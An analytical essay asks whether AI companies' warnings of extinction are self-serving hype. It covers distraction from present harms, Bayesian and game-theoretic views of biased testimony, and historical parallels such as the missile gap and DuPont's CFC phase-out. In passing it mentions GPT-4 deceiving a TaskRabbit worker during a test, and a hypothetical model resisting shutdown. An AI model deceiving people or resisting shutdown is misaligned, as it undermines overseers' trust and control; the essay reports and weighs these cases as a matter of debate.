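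By 2026 writers were using "criti-hype" in a different sense. Jones defines it as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, which shifts the blame from Vinsel's credulous critics to companies that exaggerate their own faults. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a charge closer to Vinsel's in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who insisted that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, was imminent wanted to slow its development but only accelerated it.

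In either sense, a claim is criti-hype only if it is inflated. A journalist who accurately reports that a model can break into banks may also impress the bank's competitors, but she has not hyped anything. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore assumes the version of the marketing claim that says the warning is false, and that version needs its own evidence.

Publicity also has to turn into sales, and when AI companies pay to reach households, they mostly advertise usefulness, presumably because their marketing departments think it sells better than warnings of extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other adverts he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy. Anthropic's commercial that alluded to AI killing everyone looks like an exception. Serazio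 regards the adverts and the warnings as parts of the same pitch, in which the warnings make AI look powerful and the adverts make a "deeply unpopular" technology acceptable. But if the warnings contribute to that unpopularity, the companies are spending some of their advertising budget on counteracting their own warnings.

### Do the warnings hide present harms?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk up a possible future catastrophe so that present harms seem small and only the makers of AI seem able to manage the danger. He sees this as the opposite of what American cigarette companies did. In December 1953 the heads of several of them met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly.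 Other industries later copied them. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down the risk from its reactors.

Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, bases his case on a change in official language. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months afterwards, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

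The sequence of events is consistent with a successful distraction, but ChatGPT was also released between 2021 and 2023, which gave officials a separate reason to change their minds. The praise for voluntary rules is stronger evidence, since a politician who took the risk of extinction seriously would presumably want something stricter. Kayser-Bril finds it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they planned it in secret.

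Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments of this kind from the press, including a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, and put them in a logical form. The first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves;
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks;
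- political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They doubt that the talk caused the growth in investment, and note that more money could pay for work on both present and future risks. They accept that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but think that the industry's wealth and power explain this better. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually while playing down the risks. Kayser-Bril uses the same history to argue that AI companies have found a new strategy. The two readings are compatible, because executives may get a hearing whatever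 they say and still choose to talk about the danger that is least damaging for them to discuss.

On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies do respond publicly to present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". That year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted as much fear as possible would be unlikely to silence its frightened employees, though it might well want to control who gave the warnings and how.

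For the fourth effect, they look at legislation. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. So in these two cases, politicians had not dropped present harms. But signed bills can't rule out that politicians might have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

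Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention and money given to one cause are not always taken from another. They concede some conflicts. Someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased material from the training data, while someone worried about losing control of a superhuman AI may think this useless. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, without ruling out that distraction sometimes happens.

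Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines to test the narrower claim that the warnings distract individual readers. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the manner of the New York Times. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

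If extinction headlines crowd out other worries, people who read them should rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, readers rated it slightly more capable, by 0.18 on a five-point scale. The difference shrank to 0.12 in the third study and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that their original question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the later studies asked about the two separately. Readers' ratings of likelihood did not reliably drop either.

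These are good experiments on a short-term effect, but years of coverage might have effects that five headlines do not. The experiments also leave out institutions, which have to choose what to work on.

Critics of the industry have mostly worried about those choices. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report the complaint that talk of existential risk diverts regulators, academics and funders from serious current harms, and even helps the companies that cause them recruit staff. Others dispute that resources are skewed in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

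*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, notes that by late 2023 existential risk had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. It also said these concerns must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, which suggests that its members thought distraction was a real possibility.

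Talk of extinction could also help the companies by taking up airtime that a more effective message would have used, even if it reduced no one's concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the threat to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want public support for stronger governance of AI, so they have a reason to look for messages that affect people. If they are right, a company that feared regulation would prefer its critics to talk about extinction, and an experiment that compares extinction headlines with no headlines would not measure this benefit.

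Counting the officials, grants and news stories devoted to each kind of harm could show whether institutions are distracted, but shares alone could mislead. If a ministry has twenty people working on discrimination and hires ten more to work on extinction, the share working on discrimination falls from 100% to 67%, even though the same twenty people still work on it. If the ministry instead moves ten of the twenty to work on extinction, the critics are right that it has been distracted from discrimination. Whether the move was a mistake would still depend on how likely extinction was.

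## If the speaker profits from a warning, is the warning less likely to be true?

Even if warnings of extinction bring AI companies all the gains that sceptics allege, including investors, headlines and convenient rules, it does not follow that AI is safe. Drawing that conclusion would commit the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, whatever the evidence for it. Yet most people would rightly trust a hurricane warning from a weather service more than one from a man who sells storm shutters. The seller's motive makes his warning less reliable, but it does not change whether a hurricane is coming.

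### When a motive is relevant

Logic textbooks use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for dismissing a view because it serves the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that pollution from their factories is within the law. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the measurements could still be sound.

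The philosopher David Hitchcock doubts that people really treat a speaker's bias as proof that the speaker is wrong. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* he describes a 2005 talk on climate change. The speaker claimed on a slide that the backers of almost all criticism of climate predictions had much to lose if policies changed. When Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark usually warns listeners to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, the speaker replied that this was exactly his point. Hitchcock thinks an allegation of bias fairly puts listeners on their guard, and is a mistake only when used to prove that the other side is wrong. Serazio's remark that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement is fair by this standard, because it leaves open whether the alarm is justified.

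A motive matters most when the speaker asks for trust. If the shutter seller says "believe me, a big one is coming", his profit is a good reason to hesitate, but if he hands over the official forecast, the customer can read it for herself. Hitchcock applies this distinction to the actress Brigitte Bardot, who campaigned against Canada's seal hunt in 2006. An official of the Fur Council of Canada responded by listing her convictions for inciting hatred. Hitchcock considers the reply relevant because the press had reported no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal that drew attention due to her fame.

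Warnings about AI often combine argument with testimony. An engineer may argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Anyone can check that argument for flaws, regardless of who pays the engineer. But if he adds that he has watched an unreleased model resist being switched off, listeners have only his word for it, so it matters that he owns shares in the company.

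In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives an example of how facts about a speaker can remove a reason for belief. Someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears a person nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions might still be correct, but they have no connection to the traffic. A financial motive usually weakens the connection between what a speaker says and the facts, but doesn't remove it.

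### How much a motive should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much weaker a warning becomes:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. If 100 of 1,000 alleged dangers are real, a listener who knows nothing else should give each a 10% chance of being real. Suppose a disinterested speaker warns about 90 of the 100 real dangers and, by mistake, about 90 of the 900 that are not real. Half of these warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to 50%.

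A speaker with something to sell also warns of 90 of the 100 real dangers, but he warns of 540 of the 900 unreal ones too. Only 90 of his 630 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise a listener's belief that the danger is real from 10% to about 14%. Someone who warns of all 1,000 dangers is right 100 times, so his warnings leave that belief at 10%. The likelihood ratios for the three speakers are 9, 1.5 and 1.

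So a speaker's motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to think the danger less likely than before. A listener who put the chance at 10% before the warning, then lowered it to 1% on learning that the speaker profits, would be committing the genetic fallacy. If other evidence, such as experiments and incidents, had already persuaded her that the chance was 40%, the warning would leave her estimate at 40%.

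These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often AI executives would warn of extinction if AI were harmless, but the calculation shows that this is what the two sides disagree about. A sceptic who thinks executives would say the same things whether or not AI was dangerous should ignore their warnings, while someone who thinks they would rarely invent such a story should take the warnings seriously. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, analyse fallacies in this way, arguing that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on the probabilities involved. "He profits from saying so" is therefore a strong objection to some warnings and a weak one to others.

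### Could a warning be evidence of safety?

A warning is evidence against a danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger isn't real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real. A company would warn about only 30 of these, because admitting real dangers would bring lawsuits, but it would warn about 540 of the other 900 because those warnings make good publicity. Of its 570 warnings, 30 would be correct, so hearing one should lower the estimated probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 5%.

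Some speakers may be more likely to warn of a danger when it is less serious. A car maker that knew its petrol tanks exploded would have good reason to keep quiet, whereas one whose cars were merely fast might be happy to call them dangerous. The economists Harbaugh and To (2005) found a related effect in a model of people deciding whether to announce good news about themselves. Among people with good news, the least impressive gain most from announcing it, so an announcement can make the speaker look worse. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) mention a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants somewhat below them disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones.

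By analogy, an AI company with a formidable model might let others talk about it, while a company that had fallen behind might call its own model terrifying. This could be a reason to doubt a vague boast about one product. It applies less well to warnings of extinction, because a speaker can favor false warnings only if he has some idea which ones are false. No executive knows whether AI will kill everyone. An executive with no inside knowledge on this question would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, so his warning should not change how likely we think it is.

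### What words can convey when lying is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk from a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants the listener to do something slightly different from what the listener would choose. They found that the speaker reports only a range that contains what he knows.

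For example, suppose a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, while the speaker always wants precautions 10 points higher. If the listener believed exact figures, the speaker would report 50 when the truth was 40. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the speaker would add more to compensate, and exact figures would no longer be informative.

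The speaker can still communicate truthfully with two vague words. Suppose "low" means a danger below 30 and "high" means a danger above 30. The listener responds to each word with precautions at the middle of its range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the danger is 20, the speaker wants precautions of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "low". If the danger is 40, he wants 50 and truthfully says "high". The dividing line is 30 because at that level he wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

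If the speaker wants only one extra point of precaution, he can credibly distinguish as many as seven categories. If he wants 25 or more extra points, he can't credibly distinguish any, and the listener learns nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes the two extreme cases. A speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while the words of a speaker with directly opposed interests amount to babbling.

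An AI executive falls between these extremes. He would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, so he has some interest in the public judging the danger correctly. But he may also want people to be more afraid than the facts justify, or less afraid if he expects fear to bring regulation. Judging by the model, listeners may learn something from whether such a person sounds worried or calm, but should give little weight to whether he puts the risk at 10% or 15%.

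### What silence conveys when claims can be checked

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts cheap talk with the opposite extreme, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studied that case with a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of them, but a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law prevents him from misreporting them.

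Suppose the models of ten AI companies each received a different score, from 1 to 10, for skill at hacking. Every company wants to look powerful. The company with a 10 publishes its score. Buyers now know that each silent company has a 9 or less, with an average of 5, so the company with a 9 publishes too. The company with an 8 has the same reason to publish, and so on down to the company with a 1, whose score buyers can infer even if it publishes nothing. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so he does best to disclose everything.

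If a company calls its model frighteningly capable and could easily prove it, but doesn't, listeners should therefore suspect that the evidence is weaker than the claim. However, Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure has no downside and buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Publishing a list of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers, so a company has an innocent reason to keep the list secret.

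What a company's silence means also depends on which facts it would like to hide. If danger is a selling point, silence about it suggests that the AI model is weak. If danger is an embarrassment, as it was for cigarette makers, silence might mean that the danger is worse than people think. And if people expect the threat of lawsuits to make companies reveal bad news, silence can be reassuring, as *No news is good news* implies.

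Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are less so. Newspaper readers are in a similar position. Someone who remembers only one test of GPT-4, in which it lied to a TaskRabbit worker about its eyesight, should assume that most of the other tests were less newsworthy.

Real audiences are probably less suspicious than Milgrom's buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* reports laboratory experiments in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other side to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Withholding information would have gained them nothing if the other side had always assumed the worst.

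### Acts and admissions that cost something

When false claims are easy to make, listeners can look at what people do. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when an expensive act carries information, using the example of an employer who cannot tell strong job applicants from weak ones. A strong worker's output is worth 2 and a weak worker's is worth 1. Each unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5.

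Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A strong worker who studies ends up with 1.25 (2 minus 0.75), which is more than the 1 he would get without studying. A weak worker who studies ends up with 0.5 (2 minus 1.5), so he doesn't study. The employer can then identify the strong workers by their education, even if they learned nothing useful. But if the employer required only 0.8 units, a weak worker who studied would end up with 1.2. Everyone would then study, and the employer couldn't use education to identify the strong workers.

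An act can therefore be expensive without showing what the speaker believes. A million-dollar advertising campaign about hurricanes pays off equally well for a shutter seller who believes the forecast and one who doesn't. Closing his shop in the busiest week and driving his family inland would be better evidence that he believes it, because a seller who thought the forecast was nonsense would lose his best sales and gain nothing. In the case of AI, giving up shares or delaying a profitable model could be a similar costly signal. It would still show only that the speaker believes the warning, which could be wrong.

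An admission that damages the speaker is credible for a similar reason. Suppose someone would lose money by giving a warning, and so warns about only 30 of the 100 real dangers and 18 of the 900 unreal ones. He stays silent about most of the real dangers, but 30 of his 48 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise belief from 10% to about 63%. That is a larger increase than the disinterested speaker's warning produced. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes the same point about political leaders, who can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser's.

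American courts rely on this idea when they decide which second-hand statements a jury may hear. They normally exclude such statements, but make an exception for one so damaging to the person who made it that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) concerned Reginald Harris, whose rental car had 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. Harris admitted he was transporting the drugs and said they belonged to a man named Williamson.

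The Court held that the exception covered only the parts of the confession that damaged Harris himself. Blaming Williamson might even have helped Harris, since minor members of a conspiracy often receive shorter sentences if they help catch the leaders. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor observed that a lie can be especially convincing when the liar surrounds it with truths that incriminate him.

Some AI companies make a statement with the same two parts, saying that their technology could kill everyone and that careful companies like themselves should therefore lead its development. Even if the first part is a damaging admission, it doesn't support the second. The first part also may not be damaging, because, as the earlier example of the investor showed, a warning can raise a company's value unless investors think an alarmed government might well halt the technology.

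### Arguments and witnesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* rejects the claim that such warnings are just marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that this has no bearing on how very intelligent machines would behave. To learn that, they argue, people have to study the technology and ask, for example, whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

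They add that they and others warned about the danger before these companies existed, and that they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI would probably make it worse. They also accuse the companies of playing the danger down. They say that Altman wrote about the threat to humanity in 2015 but did not mention it when he addressed Congress in 2023, listing instead privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy. This counts against the view that executives warn of extinction at every opportunity, but it would fit a speaker who adjusts his message to an audience with the power to regulate him.

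Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the arguments stand or fall on their own. A sceptic can reply that most people are in no position to judge them. Goldman describes a novice who has to choose between two experts and either has no opinions about their subject or doesn't trust the ones she has. A bus driver who reads one computer scientist's argument that superhuman AI would be uncontrollable, and another's argument that this is a fantasy, may find both convincing. She will have to decide whom to believe, and then motives matter again. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on testimony when they mention a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers who share their concern. (They have a book to sell, too.)

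The sceptic can add that warnings from many speakers may be little stronger as evidence than a warning from one. Suppose ten speakers warn of a danger, each with the interested speaker's likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they reached their conclusions independently, the ratios multiply to about 58, and belief rises from 10% to about 87%. If they share a motive so strong that either all of them would warn or none would, the other nine add nothing, and belief rises only to 14%. Colleagues who own shares in the same company and have seen the same unpublished tests are probably closer to the second case. Professors who own no shares may not be independent either, if they took their argument from the same few books. Agreement among people who call the danger imaginary is also weaker evidence if they have investors or employers in common.

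This reply weakens the testimony, but it does not show that the danger is small. If the testimony from both sides is worthless, the listener keeps the estimate of the risk she had from other evidence.

In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks whether people who suspect that some or all experts are biased, but cannot tell which, are in a hopeless situation. Goldman's comparison with a criminal trial suggests that they need not be. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. Similarly, the bus driver can find out whether a speaker has worked with the systems he describes and whether he said the same thing before he owned any shares.

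The bus driver can also look for someone with separate information. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024), a leader weighs an adviser who shares her views but knows little that she doesn't against a more biased adviser with information of his own. After hearing from ten employees of one AI company, the bus driver might therefore learn more from a security firm that has run its own tests than from an eleventh employee, even though the firm also sells protection.

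## How did earlier warnings from people with something to sell turn out?

Nobody has a full count of how often warnings from people who stood to gain from them proved right. In several old disputes, though, it is now fairly clear who stood to gain and whether the danger was real.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next three years many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. The highest estimates of Soviet missile strength came from the US Air Force, which needed a large Soviet force to justify the large fleet of bombers and missiles it wanted.

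Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, traced the estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers in a 1968 internal review (CIA, 1970). In December 1957 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by mid-1960 to mid-1961. By February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 launchers. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate was 10 to 25, which was still too high. A later estimate put the number of missiles in place at only four (The American Prospect, 1994). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

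In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection for the CIA, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 ICBMs to an earlier Air Force warning of a bomber gap. That warning assumed that a Moscow factory built bombers in batches of ten. CIA analysts studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that each batch held only five planes, which halved the estimate. Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts then essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

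The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained if the Soviet threat looked small. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figure seriously, partly because the motive behind it seemed obvious. The Army and Navy's estimate was still too high, but it was the closest of the official estimates.

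A warning also came from Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas, an American ICBM. In August 1958 he told the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, that the Soviet Union had tested many more ICBMs than the six the agency had counted. An investigation found nothing to support this. Lanphier was unconvinced. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests, so he thought six tests were too few to be consistent with a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960. He was right about the inconsistency, but it arose because the forecast was wrong.

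Most of these people may have believed what they said. CIA analysts with no military service's budget to defend also believed that the Soviet Union wanted a huge missile force, and the Arms Control Association says the Air Force's motives are hard to establish. Until January 1960, the official figures were estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and listeners easily mistook them for estimates of how many it would build. The claim was also hard to refute. Intelligence officers at the Air Force's bomber command said that the missing missiles were in barn silos and medieval monasteries, and only photographs of every possible site could prove them wrong.

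Bird and Bird write that after Sputnik the United States started or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. As president he supported a new ICBM, the Minuteman, and his government decided to build a thousand of them. There was no gap for these weapons to close, though they may have deterred the Soviet Union later. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tells him on a tape in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the gap was a "myth" that "did great harm".

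### Cybercrime losses

Companies that sell antivirus software and firewalls gain when customers believe that cybercrime is very costly. The danger is real, but for years estimates of the losses came largely from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) found that in most of these surveys a few very large answers dominated the total, and that one or two people could account for more than half of it.

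Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime and scales up the answers to a country of 200 million adults. If one person reports losing $50,000, that answer alone adds $50 to the average and $10 billion to the national total. That person may have misremembered, added a zero or counted a bad investment, and nobody checks. People who understate their losses cannot cancel out this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

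Shostack (2011), in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, quotes his colleagues Florêncio and Herley, who conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in findings from cybercrime surveys, though he argues for a small exception. Florêncio and Herley worked at Microsoft, which had reason to welcome lower cybercrime figures because it sold much of the software that criminals attacked. But their argument is about arithmetic, and anyone can check it.

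Ross Anderson, Richard Clayton and colleagues tried to measure the costs of cybercrime directly in 2012, and again seven years later. Clayton (2020) said in a talk that the 2012 study put the cost of tax and benefit fraud at hundreds of dollars per person, and that of older kinds of fraud that had moved online, such as bank fraud, at tens of dollars. Crimes that exist only because of computers cost about ten cents per person, while defences cost about $100. By Clayton's account, the second study found much the same.

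The ratio of a thousand to one between defence and pure cybercrime exaggerates the waste, because the same defences also protect people against the larger frauds. Losses might also have been much higher without them. Still, Anderson and his colleagues concluded, in the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, that it would make economic sense to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. They did not think the threat imaginary. About half of all property crime now happens online, according to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), their second study. A buyer could therefore be right to fear the crime and still be paying for the wrong remedy. (The figures are also at least seven years old, so they say little about what attacks cost today.)

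### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 1 January 2000 for 1 January 1900. Consultants and software companies warned of widespread failures and sold repairs. Little went wrong on the day, after work whose cost Slate puts at about $100 billion in the United States and $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide.

People have argued since then about whether the repairs worked or were never needed. A quiet New Year was likely in either case, so it is little evidence for either side. There was also no firm forecast to compare it with. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted that it could not predict what would happen, because "The data simply does not exist."

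A year later, in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, the same committee judged that the spending had been necessary. But the committee had an interest in that conclusion after raising the alarm for almost two years, and Slate points out that it avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, defended the spending by arguing that private companies had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that their boards would not have let them waste it. This would be good evidence if the boards had judged the danger independently, but it adds little if they hired the same consultants as the government and feared the same lawsuits. Witnesses at Horn's last hearing were already asking for a similar effort to protect government computers from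 attack, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000).

A better test would compare countries that spent heavily with countries that did not. If both had equally few failures, much of the money was probably wasted. But the records from abroad are unreliable. Senator Bob Bennett, the chairman of the Senate committee, said in the Deseret News that other countries had more failures than the press covered, because many people were too embarrassed to report them. Countries that started late may also have benefited from repairs that software companies had already made for their American customers.

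The evidence is more direct for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts. By late 1999 the Senate committee had learned that these chips failed much less often than experts had predicted. That part of the warning was exaggerated, and people could find this out before the deadline because they could examine the chips themselves.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

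Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) describe DuPont's response in *There's Money in the Air*. The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked politicians to wait two or three years for better science and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users against them.

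In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. By then it was earning little from its main CFCs. It had identified substitutes in the 1970s, but customers would not pay for them while CFCs remained cheap. DuPont expected that if governments restricted CFCs, the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, in a market few competitors could enter.

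Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made the choice in 1986, when it already understood the commercial advantages.

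The danger to the ozone layer was real. Aircraft measurements in 1987 gave strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. The treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). INSEAD (2026), a business school, notes that the ozone layer is healing. The EPA expects 295 million fewer cases of one form of skin cancer over a century (*Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*). In 1988, someone who asked only who would profit from the ozone scare might have called it a sales campaign for expensive refrigerants. Some critics did reason this way, and they were wrong about the ozone.

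DuPont's least accurate warnings were about regulation. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such predictions. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and President George Bush then set the deadline at the end of 1995. The switch to substitutes went more easily than DuPont had feared, which in some ways hurt the company. Electronics companies, for example, began to clean circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for the new chemicals.

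### Tobacco and asbestos

Cigarette makers had no substitute whose sales would rise if governments banned cigarettes. After meeting at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying they did not believe their products injured health. As late as 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

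The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. In 1935 the president of one American asbestos manufacturer wrote to a lawyer at another that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they were. Workers kept dying from asbestos for decades afterwards.

These manufacturers didn't call their products deadly, evidently because they expected fear to drive away customers and bring lawsuits. This suggests that companies can't usually sell more by making such warnings.

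### Makers of the danger and sellers of protection

A profit motive lay behind both the false warning about Soviet missiles and DuPont's justified support for controls on CFCs, so a listener could not have told them apart by motive alone. What the speaker sells is a more useful clue. Sellers of protection, like the Air Force or an antivirus company, usually gain if people overestimate the danger, while makers of the dangerous thing usually gain if people underestimate it.

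DuPont is the best illustration because it doubted the danger of CFCs while it depended on them, then stressed that danger once it hoped to sell the replacements. But the evidence also became much stronger in those years, so an honest company with no substitutes to sell might have changed its mind, though perhaps more slowly.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not fit the pattern. His government made the missiles, yet he exaggerated their number, boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that what mattered was that Americans "believed in our power". Makers have reason to exaggerate a danger when it proves that their product works, as it does for missiles. Cigarette makers lack that reason because the harm is an unwanted side effect.

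An AI company resembles all of these people in some way. It makes the hazard and sells defences against it, which again raises the question of protection rackets. Like Khrushchev, it also wants the world to believe in its power. A company can also sell protection without admitting to much danger. In the early 1950s the tobacco company Lorillard advertised that the new filter in its Kent cigarettes, which contained asbestos, protected smokers' health.

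The most flattering comparison for an AI company that warns about AI and asks for rules is probably DuPont after 1986. But DuPont's remedy was to stop making the dangerous chemical and sell a different one, whereas AI companies usually propose to build more AI, more carefully.

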